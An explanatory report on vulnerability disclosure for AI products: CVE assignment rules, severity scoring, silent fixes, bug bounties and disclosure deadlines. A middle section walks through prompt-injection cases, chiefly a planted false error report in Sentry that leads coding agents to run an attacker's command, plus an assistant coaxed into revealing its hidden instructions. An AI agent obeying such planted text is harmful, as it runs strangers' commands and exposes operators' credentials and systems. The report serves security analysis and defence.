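# Security flaws in AI systems that get no CVE number: bounties, silent fixes and design risks

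## How a software flaw is reported, numbered and announced

A security vulnerability is a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to read, change or block what they should not. When a researcher finds one in a web browser, for example, the maker normally repairs it, publishes a notice and attaches a CVE ID, a public number that users can look up to check whether their version has the flaw. Makers of AI products sometimes skip the notice and the CVE ID. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub all paid rewards for reports that outsiders could hijack their AI coding tools and steal access keys, but none published a notice or assigned a CVE ID, which left people on older versions unaware of the risk.

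CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a list kept by the CVE Program, a voluntary international effort whose secretariat is the US non-profit MITRE. The definition of a vulnerability in the program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) covers weaknesses that harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. It also covers conditions that allow someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy", which matters a good deal for AI. Someone therefore has to decide what the policy was, usually the company that made the product. The consequences fall largely on the operator, the person or organisation that runs or builds on the product.

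### From the finder to a fix

The finder of a flaw may be an academic, a customer, a professional bug hunter or someone running an AI tool over source code. The finder first reports the flaw to the vendor through whatever channel the vendor offers, and at this point only the two of them know of it. A vulnerability disclosure programme is a channel with published rules and no payment, while a bug bounty also pays for valid reports. Many programmes ask for coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor first and publishes after a fix or on an agreed date. The CVE Program prescribes no disclosure policy to the organisations that assign its numbers. If the vendor has no channel, the finder either gives up or publishes the flaw before a fix exists, which informs attackers as well.

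The vendor then triages the report, which means reproducing the problem, checking whether anyone has reported it before, and judging whether it breaks a security promise or is merely a bug. The vendor may also conclude that the product behaves as intended, in which case the remaining steps usually do not happen. At a forum on AI-assisted bug hunting that the CVE Program (2026) held on 30 July 2026, participants described triage as the main bottleneck. Some had seen report volumes rise tenfold or more, with duplicates, false positives and polished accounts of flaws that do not exist. These are the impressions of people who chose to attend, and the organisers treated their survey as a trial run, so the tenfold figure is not an average. Still, a true report can sit for months among false ones, known only to its finder.

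At about this stage, vendors usually attach a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The assessor answers a fixed set of questions, and a formula turns the answers into a score. The questions include whether an attacker can reach the product over a network, whether the attack requires an account, whether a victim must do something, and how much harm follows.

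A worked case makes this less mysterious. The Common Weakness Enumeration, or CWE, is a public catalogue of types of weakness, and among the CVE records filed under CWE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* is CVE-2026-126767. It concerns REMS, a monitoring product from the company OpsTree with a built-in chat assistant, which a logged-in user could induce to reveal its hidden instructions. CVSS version 3.1 gives each answer a weight. Here they are 0.85 for access over a network, 0.77 for an easy attack, 0.62 for an attacker who needs an ordinary account and 0.85 for an attack that requires nothing of a victim:

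- Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 ≈ 2.84
- Impact = 6.42 × 0.22 ≈ 1.41, where 0.22 stands for a small loss of confidentiality and no other harm
- Score = 2.84 + 1.41 ≈ 4.25, which the formula rounds up to 4.3, or "medium"

If the assessor had rated the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability as high, the same formula would have given 8.8. For AI products, this rating is the sensitive part of the calculation, because the harm depends on what the vendor or the operator has connected the model to. The score also depends on the version of CVSS. CVE-2026-123653, a flaw in the open-source AI tool DeepSeek-Reasonix, has a score of 5.3 under version 4.0, 6.3 under version 3.1 and 7.5 under version 2. These scores do not measure the probability of attack, but an operator with several hundred open flaws and no scores has little to go on when choosing where to start.

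Next, the vendor's engineers change the code and release a new version. The DeepSeek-Reasonix flaw affects versions 2.0 to 2.52.0 and was fixed in version 2.53.0. A release protects only those who install it, and people install an update sooner when they know it fixes a security flaw. While no fix exists, operators can often switch off a feature or withdraw a permission, provided someone tells them to.

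### The number, the record and the notice

Only a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) may assign a CVE ID, and only within a scope that the CVE Program has approved. Many CNAs are vendors that number the flaws in their own products. Others are open-source foundations, national response teams, researchers, vulnerability databases and companies that run bug bounties. According to Semgrep's *The CVE program's new rules*, bodies called Roots each oversee a group of CNAs. A CNA of last resort takes the cases that no other CNA covers.

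The CNA with the closest scope, often the vendor, has the right of first refusal in assigning a CVE ID. If a flaw is already public and the vendor declines to number it or does not answer within 72 hours, a Root must judge for itself whether the flaw is a vulnerability. If the Root decides that it is, it must have another CNA assign an ID within 72 hours of learning of the refusal. The CVE Program sets no such deadline for a flaw that is still secret. If the vendor denies that there is a vulnerability, the finder has to open a dispute. If the vendor admits the flaw but prefers not to number it, the finder can ask the CNA of last resort.

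This last route can leave a flaw without a number, because a CNA must reject a CVE ID if nobody discloses the flaw. A finder who agrees to keep a flaw secret permanently therefore gives up the ID. The CVE Program may have had such agreements in mind when it added a rule in August 2026 requiring each CNA to offer a way to request an ID without terms that restrict assigning or publishing it. A CNA that does not offer this loses its right of first refusal.

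It is reasonable to let the vendor decide first, because it knows the code and a single decision-maker prevents one flaw from getting two numbers. But this makes the vendor the first judge of a flaw in its own product, and it has a reputation to protect. Outsiders can also assign IDs, as the security companies VulnCheck and VulDB did for REMS and DeepSeek-Reasonix. At the July forum, Jerry Gamblin of the security company Empirical Security described CVE as the solution to a naming problem. The description is apt, because without a shared ID, a customer, a vendor and a scanner maker who each use a different label for a flaw cannot easily establish that they mean the same one.

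The ID is a label for a CVE record, which the CNA publishes. The record must identify at least one product as affected or possibly affected, describe the flaw, give its type or cause if the CNA can determine it, and link to at least one other public source. It should also list the fixed versions. A CNA that makes an ID public has 72 hours to publish the record, but nothing guarantees that anyone will request an ID promptly. The REMS flaw became public on 20 September 2026. VulnCheck reserved the ID on 11 November and published the record within ten minutes. For the 52 days between those dates, anyone relying only on the CVE list could not have learned about the flaw.

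An advisory is a vendor's public notice that a flaw exists, whom it affects and what to do about it. Under the CNA rules, a vendor that assigns CVE IDs must have a web location for advisories or similar information that people can read without logging in. The rules recommend, but do not require, that the vendor publish an advisory for each flaw with a CVE ID. Operators who get a CVE record without an advisory know they have a problem, but may not know how to work around it or how to check whether an attacker has already broken in.

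### From the national database to the operator

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists CVE records in its National Vulnerability Database. NIST used to try to analyse every record and add severity scores and product details, which it calls enrichment, but it could not keep up. CVE submissions rose by 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025, according to Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026). In April 2026 NIST announced that it would enrich only some records and label the others "Not Scheduled", as MeriTalk reported. According to ITPro, NIST gives priority to flaws that the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists as known to be exploited, and to flaws in software that the federal government uses or that a 2021 executive order classes as critical. Users can email NIST to ask it to enrich other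 records.

NIST acknowledges that these criteria may miss some high-impact flaws. A flaw in a newly popular AI coding tool could well be one of them. Unless it falls into one of the three groups, it can have a CVE ID and still lack NIST's product data.

That data matters because few operators read the database themselves. They run a scanner, a program that compares an inventory of installed software with the versions in CVE records and raises an alert when two entries match. This matching is unreliable even for conventional software. Aubrey Olandt of the software company Red Hat told the CVE Program's forum that inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers make it hard to connect a flaw in a component with the products that contain it, which leads to false alarms and manual work. The record for DeepSeek-Reasonix includes a standard product identifier that a scanner can use, but the record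 for REMS has none. A scanner that depends on CVE records raises no alert for a flaw without one, so its report looks the same as the report for a product without flaws.

Finally, the operator decides how urgent the flaw is, tests the new version and installs it. As Ray Carney of the security company Tenable told the forum, a CVE record identifies a vulnerability but does not establish what an organisation should fix first. Many operators keep a pinned version, an older release that stays in use until someone changes it, because an unannounced update can break their own systems. They need a reason to upgrade, which normally comes from an advisory or an alert. A hosted service runs on the vendor's machines and changes without any action by the customer. But if nobody tells customers about the flaw, they have no reason to ask whether someone exploited it before the repair.

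### A fix, a payment, an advisory and a CVE ID

Because these four things often arrive together, people tend to treat one as evidence of the rest. They involve separate decisions.

| Event | Who decides | Who learns of the flaw through it |
|---|---|---|
| Fix | The vendor, or the project's maintainers | Nobody outside, unless the release notes mention it |
| Payment | Whoever runs the bounty, usually the vendor | Nobody new, since the finder already knows |
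| Advisory | The vendor | Anyone who follows the vendor's notices |
| CVE ID with its record | A CNA, often the vendor | Anyone who searches the list or runs a scanner |

A silent fix is a security fix that a vendor ships with no advisory, no CVE ID and no security note in the release notes. A company can also pay a bounty without announcing the flaw, because the payment is between the company and the finder and doesn't oblige the company to tell its customers anything. In the case at the start of this section, Anthropic paid $100 and GitHub paid $500, according to The Next Web. A CVE ID can exist without a fix, as in the REMS record, which names no fixed version and links to a notice from VulnCheck but none from OpsTree. CNAs should assign an ID to a vulnerability whether or not a fix is available. Finally, a vendor can publish an advisory alone, warning customers and recommending a change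 of settings without ever requesting an ID.

Even when several of these events occur, they may happen far apart. At the Black Hat security conference in 2026, researchers described a flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool, that let outsiders run commands and steal credentials. According to eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* (2026), Anthropic issued several patches before it assigned CVE-2026-54316, so nobody could look up that number when the earlier patches came out to learn what they were for.

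A finder may publish its own report of a flaw, separate from any notice by the vendor. Microsoft's threat researchers, for instance, described publicly how an automated version of Anthropic's Claude Code could expose secrets. Their report is useful, but an operator who watches only Anthropic's notices might not see it.

### Models, agents and instructions hidden in text

The AI products in this report are built around a large language model (here "model"), a program that takes in text and continues it one fragment at a time. Its behaviour comes from training on large amounts of text, so when it goes wrong there is usually no faulty line of code to correct. An agent is a model connected to tools that let it run commands, read files or post messages. An agent that misreads a web page may therefore delete a file or send a password to a stranger, whereas a chatbot would only give a bad answer.

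Prompt injection means placing text where a model will read it, so that the model follows it as an instruction. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* describes an example using Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running software. An attacker plants a false error report, a developer asks a coding agent to fix the open errors, and the agent runs the attacker's command. The security company Tenet claims the attack succeeded in 85 per cent of its controlled tests, against agents that included Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex. By Tenet's own count, the attack could have reached 2,388 organisations.

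In a typical jailbreak, the user tries to make the model produce what its vendor has forbidden, whereas the developer in the Sentry case did nothing wrong and was the victim. The distinction between jailbreaks and prompt injection is not always clear. The REMS user extracted the assistant's hidden instructions through the ordinary chat window, but the record still classes this as prompt injection.

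Prompt injection is hard to prevent because the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and whatever the agent has fetched from outside all reach the model as one sequence of text. Older software had a similar problem with databases, where attackers typed commands into forms meant for names and addresses. Programmers largely solved it by sending the command and the user's entry separately, so that the database never treats the entry as a command. A language model has no equally firm separation. Developers label the parts and train the model to give their own instructions priority, but the labels are part of the same sequence, and the model usually, but not always, follows that priority.

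CWE goes further, saying that models are designed to treat all instructions as legitimate and often have no way to tell which are malicious. The first claim is too strong, given the training just mentioned. The second seems right, and better labels would not entirely remove the difficulty, because users often want an agent to obey text that it finds. It is normal, for example, to ask an agent to "follow the set-up steps in this file". Whether a sentence in the file is a legitimate step or an attack depends on who wrote it and with what authority, and the wording may not reveal either.

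### Architectural risk

An architectural risk is one that follows from a system's design and that no single code change removes. A letterbox in a front door is an everyday example, because a thief can reach through it and hook car keys off the hall table. The letterbox is not broken, so there is nothing to repair. The owner can move the keys, fit a cage behind the slot or do without a letterbox, but each option is less convenient.

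When an agent reads messages from strangers and has access to a company's systems, its vendor can restrict its tools, filter the incoming text or require a human to approve each command. Each measure lowers the risk but also makes the agent less useful. Default settings also matter, because most customers keep them. eSecurity Planet reported that the researchers at Black Hat found similar default configurations across the vendors, so organisations using the agents in automated workflows could inherit the same exposure.

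The path from report to update depends on identifying a product, a range of affected versions and, ideally, a version that fixes the flaw. This is possible for some prompt injection flaws. The one in DeepSeek-Reasonix was in a single function, so its record could include advice to upgrade to version 2.53.0. But no version fixes the general tendency of models to follow text that they were only supposed to read.

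## What research on older software disclosure found

For decades, people who found flaws in ordinary software argued with vendors about how soon to publish them. Supporters of publication said vendors fix flaws promptly only under public pressure, while opponents replied that every published flaw helps attackers. Researchers have since tested both claims and found evidence for each.

### From mailing lists to deadlines

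In the early 1990s, people who reported a software flaw privately could do little if the vendor ignored them. Some turned to Bugtraq, a public mailing list started in 1993. Its members posted all the technical details of a flaw, sometimes with attack code and sometimes before a patch existed, a practice they called full disclosure. The public posts made flaws harder for vendors to ignore, but attackers could also read them.

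In October 2000, CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that passes flaw reports from finders to vendors, adopted a compromise policy of publishing each flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor had a patch. MITRE had launched the CVE list in September 1999 with 321 entries, but it did not require anyone to publish a flaw.

Google (2010) proposed a 60-day limit for critical flaws. Its reasoning focused more on users than vendors, because users who know about a flaw can disable a service, restrict access or ask the vendor for more information while they wait for a patch. Google moved to 90 days in February 2015, and its Project Zero team, which looks for flaws in widely used software, made the 90-day limit well known.

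Google Project Zero (2019) based its case for the deadline on more than a decade in which its researchers had let vendors set the publication date. Many fixes took over six months, and others never came. Under the deadline, vendors fixed 95.5 per cent of 2,131 flaws in time, according to the team's count of July 2025. The team published the other 95 without a patch. There was no control group, so vendors may have become faster for other reasons. Project Zero also acknowledges that some vendors put its reports ahead of other people's, so part of the improvement may have come from vendors delaying fixes for flaws reported by less famous finders.

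If a vendor refuses to issue a patch, Project Zero's policy is to publish the technical details along with its own assessment of the vendor's response. It reasons that if the vendor does not regard the report as a vulnerability, the usual restrictions on discussing vulnerabilities no longer apply.

### Why a vendor delays

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, modelled the choice of a deadline. A "social planner", such as CERT/CC, chooses the protected period T, the number of days before it publishes the flaw. The vendor then chooses τ, the day on which it releases a patch. A faster patch costs the vendor more, so the cost C(τ) falls as τ rises. The users' expected loss from attacks, L(τ, T), rises with τ, and it rises faster after publication because more attackers know about the flaw. The vendor bears only a fraction λ of this loss, for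 instance through lost customers. In simplified notation:

- The vendor minimises C(τ) + λL(τ, T), where λ is between 0 and 1
- The planner minimises C(τ) + L(τ, T)

A vendor that takes longer to patch a flaw keeps all the savings from not rushing but bears only part of the harm from the delay, so it patches later than would be best for everyone.

An example with invented figures shows why a deadline changes this. Suppose a patch on day τ costs 3,600/τ thousand dollars. Users lose a total of $1,000 a day while the flaw is secret and unpatched, and $4,000 a day once it is public and unpatched. The vendor bears a quarter of these losses. While the flaw stays secret, each day of delay costs the vendor $250, so its total cost is lowest if it patches on day 120. The combined cost to the vendor and its users is lowest on day 60. Publication raises the vendor's loss to $1,000 a day, which makes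 any delay beyond day 60 unprofitable.

| Planner publishes on | Vendor patches on | Cost of patch ($000) | Users' losses ($000) | Total ($000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No date before the patch | Day 120 | 30 | 120 | 150 |
| Day 90 | Day 90 | 40 | 90 | 130 |
| Day 60 | Day 60 | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Day 30 | Day 60 | 60 | 150 | 210 |
| Day 0 | Day 60 | 60 | 240 | 300 |

A 60-day deadline works here because the vendor expects the planner to keep to it. A 30-day deadline does not make the patch arrive sooner and only exposes users to more attackers for a month. This matches the model's general result that neither permanent secrecy nor immediate publication is best.

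The result depends on λ, how much the vendor loses when its users are harmed. A vendor that loses almost nothing has little reason to patch quickly, even after the flaw is published. The model also assumes that the vendor can write a patch, which is not possible for an architectural risk, whatever the deadline.

Telang and Wattal found in 2005 that software firms lose market value when someone discloses a flaw in their products. A vendor therefore has a reason to avoid announcing a flaw even after it has paid for the patch, and a deadline for the patch doesn't remove that reason.

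*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* makes a narrower case for disclosure. In its model, a vendor discloses a flaw by releasing an update, users decide whether the update is worth the trouble of installing, and a hacker looks for a way to attack. Disclosure can be the best policy only if the hacker can easily find unknown flaws. If AI tools have made such flaws easier to find, the case for disclosure in this model is stronger than it was when people had to search by hand.

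### What happened to patches and attacks

Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang tested whether publishing a flaw makes vendors patch it faster in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010). They combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that hosted Bugtraq. They estimated that disclosure made a vendor that had not yet patched a flaw nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment. For example, if a vendor had a constant 2 per cent chance of releasing a patch each day, disclosure would raise that chance to nearly 5 per cent and cut the average wait from 50 days to about 20.

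Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws, and open-source vendors were faster than closed-source ones. The finding that disclosure speeds up patching supports deadlines, but finders did not choose at random which flaws to publish. Some may have published because they knew a patch was close, which would make disclosure look more effective than it was.

The evidence on attacks is less favourable to disclosure. *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) used 14 honeypots, which are computers set up as bait. They have no legitimate users, so attacks on them are easy to recognise. The honeypots recorded traffic for 58 days, spread over nine periods between November 2002 and December 2003. The researchers drew 328 flaws at random from a database of CVE entries and matched the traffic to known attack patterns. In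 each period, they classed each flaw as secret, published without a patch, or published with a patch.

On average, flaws with a published patch attracted more attacks than secret flaws or published flaws without a patch. After adjustment for the passage of time, a patch for a flaw that was already public reduced attacks, but a patch for a previously unknown flaw caused a spike in attacks that then gradually declined. Attacks on secret flaws rose slowly until publication and fell rapidly afterwards.

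The spike in attacks is evidence for secrecy, because anyone who had not yet updated was in more danger just after the patch came out. It is weaker evidence for silent fixes. The researchers counted a flaw as patched only if it was also public, so they had no category for flaws patched without notice. Their results therefore cannot show whether attackers responded to the announcement or to the patch.

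The secret flaws in the sample were also a select group, because the database included only those that later became public. There were 38 in the first period and only 5 in the last. Arora and colleagues also point out that honeypots provide no data on attacks aimed at a particular organisation.

A later paper, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, adds to the case against publishing every detail at once. It found that attacks spread faster and reached more of the possible targets after full disclosure than after limited disclosure. The risk of a first attack was also higher. The paper compared two ways of disclosing a flaw, so its results bear on how much to publish and when, and do not support telling users nothing.

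These results are compatible. Publication makes vendors act faster, but it can do the same for attackers, so the net effect depends on how many users act on the news. The honeypot paper calculates that if attackers choose machines at random, the expected number of successful attacks is k × n × (1 − θ), where k is the number of attacks, n is the share of machines with the flaw and θ is the share of those that their owners have patched. With 1,000 attacks, a flaw in 20 per cent of machines and half of those patched, 100 attacks succeed. A notice might double the attacks to 2,000 but also lead more owners to patch. If θ rose to 80 per cent, 80 attacks would succeed, but if it rose to only 60 per cent, 160 would.

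### The argument for a silent fix

A vendor can use the same formula to make a reasonable case for silence. Updates take days or weeks to reach everyone. Attackers may read a notice before customers do, and many customers never read it. Eric Rescorla's 2003 work, which the honeypot paper cites, showed that a large fraction of users had not taken adequate precautions even weeks after information became available. If most machines update automatically, a notice might increase attacks while doing little to increase patching.

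A silent fix works only if attackers overlook the patch. In *How Open Should Open Source Be?* (2011), Adam Barth and colleagues examined how likely that was for Mozilla's Firefox browser. Mozilla placed security fixes in public code before shipping them to users. For 260 of 300 days of development, an outsider could immediately identify security fixes because their descriptions linked to bug reports that Mozilla had closed to the public.

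Mozilla then made the descriptions vaguer. The researchers showed that software could still find likely security fixes from other clues, such as who had written the change. An attacker who examined at most two changes a day could have added five months of exposure over an eight-month period. The researchers advised keeping security fixes out of public code until release, which is an argument for a short period of real secrecy rather than disguising fixes in public code.

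Li and Paxson reached a similar conclusion in a larger study, *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (2017). They studied over 4,000 fixes in 682 open-source projects and found that attackers who watch the code can often learn of a flaw weeks or months before it is publicly disclosed.

Xinda Wang and colleagues looked for silent fixes in *Detecting "0-Day" Vulnerability* (2019). They trained a classifier on more than 4,700 patches for flaws with CVE entries, then applied it to OpenSSL, LibreSSL and BoringSSL, three related code libraries for encrypting internet traffic. They found 12 secret security patches. A count from three projects is weak evidence of how common silent fixes are elsewhere, and a classifier can miss some. Related libraries can share the same flaw, so a silent fix in one may show an attacker how to attack another whose maintainers have not been told about the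 flaw.

When these studies appeared, turning a patch into a working attack, or exploit, still took skill and time. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a test by Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare. He compared the code of React, a widely used web framework, before and after several security patches, and used a language model to help build an exploit. This took half an hour, while experienced people had previously needed days.

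This is one expert's account of one case, so 30 minutes is not a typical time. Anand also knew that the patches concerned security. With a silent fix, an attacker would first have to find the relevant change among many unrelated ones, which would take longer. However, Barth's team automated much of this search in 2011, and a language model can both rank the changes and read them. Project Zero now assumes that attackers need no time to turn a patch into an exploit. It calls this "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior", according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026).

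The argument for silence is therefore much weaker than it was for software whose code or program files attackers can obtain. Even there, it only justified a delay, because a month after release, automatic updates have reached most of the people they will reach. Continued silence does not help those who remain exposed, including operators on pinned versions.

A vendor can also give notice without giving details. In a trial that Willis (2025) announced, Google Project Zero began to publicly name the affected vendor and product within about a week of reporting a flaw, along with the date the deadline would expire. Project Zero argues that knowing only that a complex product has a flaw does not help an attacker. This is less convincing once a patch exists, because attackers can then use the notice to choose which release to study. But if attackers can already find the fix on their own, the notice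 mainly helps people who can't find it without one.

### The deadlines for 2027 and 2028

Faster attacks have led two large finders of flaws to shorten their deadlines. Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gave vendors 90 days to release a patch, and the team published the details 30 days after the patch. In November 2026 the team replaced this with a fixed date that does not depend on the patch. Project Zero concluded that the extra month, which it called "soak time", no longer served a purpose, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*.

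Anthropic, which uses its Claude models to search for flaws in other people's software, announced shorter deadlines three days later.

| Finder | From | Time between report and publication |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | November 2026 | 90 days |
| Project Zero | 2 February 2027 | 60 days |
| Project Zero | 3 January 2028 | 30 days |
| Anthropic | 1 January 2027 | 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws, 45 days for others |

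The first step at Project Zero is stricter when a patch is late, because the extra month and the 14-day grace period are gone. It can be more lenient when a patch is early. A patch on day 47 now leads to publication on day 90, 13 days later than before, unless the vendor asks for an earlier date.

Both organisations give rediscovery as a reason, meaning that someone else finds the same flaw while the first finder is keeping it secret. According to The Decoder, Anand was the eleventh person in six weeks to report a flaw that let people buy goods from an online shop for nothing. In another case, a researcher agreed with the distributors of the Linux operating system to keep a flaw secret for five days. Other people who had independently found the same class of flaw published it within hours, before any distributor had a patch ready.

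Anthropic's rules are more flexible than the table suggests. *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows 14 more days for a vendor that is making progress, and lets Anthropic adjust a deadline when a repair is exceptionally complex. Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's severity rating, so a maintainer who rates a serious flaw as moderate may gain 15 days. Project Zero does not let severity affect the deadline, reasoning that it doesn't affect whether attackers will find the flaw.

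Anthropic's policy is somewhat unclear about when details will be released after a patch. Anthropic aims to share details at the deadline or after a patch, whichever comes first, but it generally waits 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. VulnCheck criticised an earlier version, which had a 45-day wait, as contradictory. Both statements could be true if Anthropic gave a brief notice first and the technical details a month later, but Anthropic does not specify this in the policy.

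These deadlines apply only to flaws that Project Zero and Anthropic find and report to the makers of the affected software. An outsider who reports a flaw in Claude Code comes under Anthropic's separate Responsible Disclosure Policy, as Infosecurity Magazine also notes. The 30-day deadline therefore does not assure Anthropic's own customers that they will hear about such a flaw. In its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, OpenAI declines to commit to strict publication timelines even for flaws in other people's products.

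In *Expanding Transparency*, Google separately commits its main bounty programme to publishing reports that are submitted from 1 December 2026 and earn $10,000 or more, at least 30 days after the fix. Payments like the $100 from Anthropic and the $500 from GitHub, described earlier, would fall far below such a threshold.

Maintainers have reason to worry about the shorter deadlines. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of the flaws, about 12 per cent. The true share could be higher, because some reports may have been recent and maintainers may have fixed flaws without telling Anthropic, but the known share is far below Project Zero's 95.5 per cent. Anthropic had also not kept strictly to its old deadline. According to Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, it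 was holding serious reports more than 90 days old and gave their maintainers another 30 days before publication.

In the economic model, a deadline that is too short exposes users without bringing the patch forward. The vendors that Project Zero consulted feared this outcome. A deadline cannot make a volunteer with a hundred reports work faster. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, warned that maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up".

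Anthropic responds that models can also help write fixes, and it includes a proposed patch with its reports where it can. If this lowers the cost of repairs enough, the best deadline in the disclosure model becomes shorter. But someone must still check the patch, release it and get users to install it, and there is less evidence that those steps have become faster. Project Zero's slower timetable seems more cautious, since it gives vendors until 2028 to prepare for a 30-day deadline.

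### Services with nothing to install

For years, cloud companies fixed flaws in hosted services without assigning CVE IDs because customers had no version to update. The CVE Program's older rules supported this practice by reserving IDs for software that customers could install or control.

Customers may still need to act after a provider fixes a flaw in its service. In 2021 researchers at the security company Wiz found that they could obtain the keys to other customers' databases in Microsoft's Azure Cosmos DB service. Microsoft disabled the vulnerable feature within two days. Any keys already copied would still work, so Microsoft told the customers it considered affected to replace their keys, but it did not assign a CVE ID.

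In June 2024, Microsoft's Security Response Center announced in *Toward greater transparency* that it would start issuing CVE IDs for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers did not need to install a patch or take any other action. Google Cloud made a similar commitment that November in *Google Cloud expands CVE program*, and said it would tag the records to show that customers did not need to act. Both commitments cover only critical flaws, and the company that runs the service normally decides which flaws are critical.

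Microsoft has applied this practice to an AI product. In June 2025 it published CVE-2025-32711 for a flaw that could let an outsider extract a customer's data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, its hosted office assistant. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw.

The usual argument for a silent fix, that a notice would expose customers who are slow to install the patch, has little force for hosted services, because no customer is left unpatched once the vendor has updated every machine. Publishing the technical details could still help someone attack a similar service at another company, which may justify withholding them for a time. But a customer who wants to check old logs for signs of a break-in needs only the dates, the affected service and the kind of data at risk.

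## Which AI flaws qualify for a CVE under the rules

In 2024, the CVE Program stopped treating cloud services as a special case, and Microsoft and Google committed to assigning CVE numbers to critical flaws in theirs. At a workshop that October, the presenters of the new rules listed technology-neutral assignment among the three biggest changes. In notes published afterwards, the CVE Program (2024) summarised the change as "Open season on cloud! And AI! Anything!"

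Rule 4.2.3 of the CVE Program's CNA Operational Rules forbids a CNA from using the type of technology as its only basis for deciding whether to assign a CVE ID. A vendor therefore can't refuse an ID merely because the flaw is in an AI product, but the rules contain several other reasons for refusing one.

The current version, 4.2.0, took effect on 25 August 2026 and does not apply retroactively to existing assignments. Version 4.1.0, in force from 14 May 2025, had the same definition of a vulnerability but less guidance on risky default settings and on bypassing security filters. In all versions, "must" marks an obligation, "should" a recommendation and "may" a free choice. Most of the rules relevant to AI flaws are at most recommendations.

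### What counts as a vulnerability

The definition in rule 4.1 has two parts: harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability, and violation of a security policy. Only a semicolon separates them, so it is unclear whether a flaw must fit both. Rule 4.1.2 suggests that one is enough, because its examples of a security impact are more access for an attacker, less availability for the target, or "another violation of security policy". A flaw with no security impact should not count.

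The CVE Program leaves the meaning of "product" to its glossary, but several rules narrow it down:

- CNAs should not assign IDs for products that were never publicly available (4.2.10)
- A CVE record must identify at least one product, using details such as supplier, name, version or date (5.1.3)
- A hosted service can be a product, and a record that lists only hosted services must carry the tag "exclusively-hosted-service" (5.1.11.1)

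A model that people download as a file with a name and a version seems to meet these conditions, and no rule excludes it.

Rule 4.1.6 matters for AI because many AI defences are filters known to be imperfect. Under the rule, a CNA should not treat the ability to get past an "inherently imperfect" detection technique as a vulnerability unless, for example, the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation contains a specific vulnerability. A spam filter is not vulnerable in this sense just because it misses one message in a thousand, but it would be if a certain character made it crash and let everything through.

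The 2024 version of the CVE Program's rules gave a different example of an exception, a product that explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern and fails to do so. This made it easier to hold a vendor to its advertising. The example is no longer in the rules, but a finder can still argue that a vendor should be held to its claims, since rule 4.4 lists the violation of a security "policy or claim" among the matters a CNA must judge.

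The August 2026 revision also expanded the rule on default settings. These settings, such as whether an agent asks before running a command, determine much of the agent's risk. In 2024 the rule was one sentence recommending that CNAs treat insecure defaults as vulnerabilities. Under the new version, they should do so if a default is surprising or poorly documented, or if it enables direct exploitation. They may decide otherwise if the default is consistently well documented and widely known. Both provisions could apply to the same default, for instance if a vendor's manual described a setting that lets strangers run commands. The rules don't settle that case, although "should" is stronger than "may". A vendor that wants to avoid a CVE ID therefore has some reason to document a dangerous default rather than change it.

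### What a CNA must do and what it can decline

A CNA with the right of first refusal (4.2.1), often the vendor, must respond to requests "in a timely manner" (3.2.4.1), though the rule doesn't specify a number of days. Once it has assigned an ID, it must tell the finder what the ID is (4.3.3). A vendor's disclosure policy must not prevent the vendor from following the rules (3.2.6.4). But a vendor can, with approval, exclude some of its own products from its scope (3.1.3), and requests about those products then go to another CNA.

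Under rule 4.2.2.1, the central recommendation, a CNA should assign an ID if it has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability, the flaw is within its scope, and someone has disclosed the flaw or is expected to. The last condition is somewhat circular, because the vendor often decides whether anyone discloses the flaw. If the vendor and the finder both keep quiet, rule 4.2.5 forbids the vendor from assigning an ID.

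Only rule 4.2.2.2 counters this. It recommends that a CNA both disclose a flaw and assign it a CVE number if the flaw could cause significant harm or requires "action or risk assessment" by anyone else. Installing an update clearly counts as action. A customer of a hosted service who has to check old logs for a break-in is doing a risk assessment, so on a natural reading the rule also covers many flaws in hosted services.

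The vendor still decides whether its own flaws meet these criteria. When the 2024 rules came out, Carlos O'Donell, writing about the free software library glibc, noted in *CNA Rules Version 4.0 update and impact to glibc CNA* (2024) that CNAs "still get to decide" what significant harm is. The CVE Program requires a Root to review serious or repeated failures to follow the rules, and its Board can revoke a CNA's status. A single departure from a recommendation is unlikely to lead to that.

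Two other rules make assignment more likely. If a vendor accepts that its product has a vulnerability, other CNAs should agree (4.1.1), but there is no matching rule for when a vendor denies having one. If a CNA can't reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort, it should assign an ID so that people can at least discuss the "Vulnerability-like" issue (4.4.3).

### How a finder can appeal

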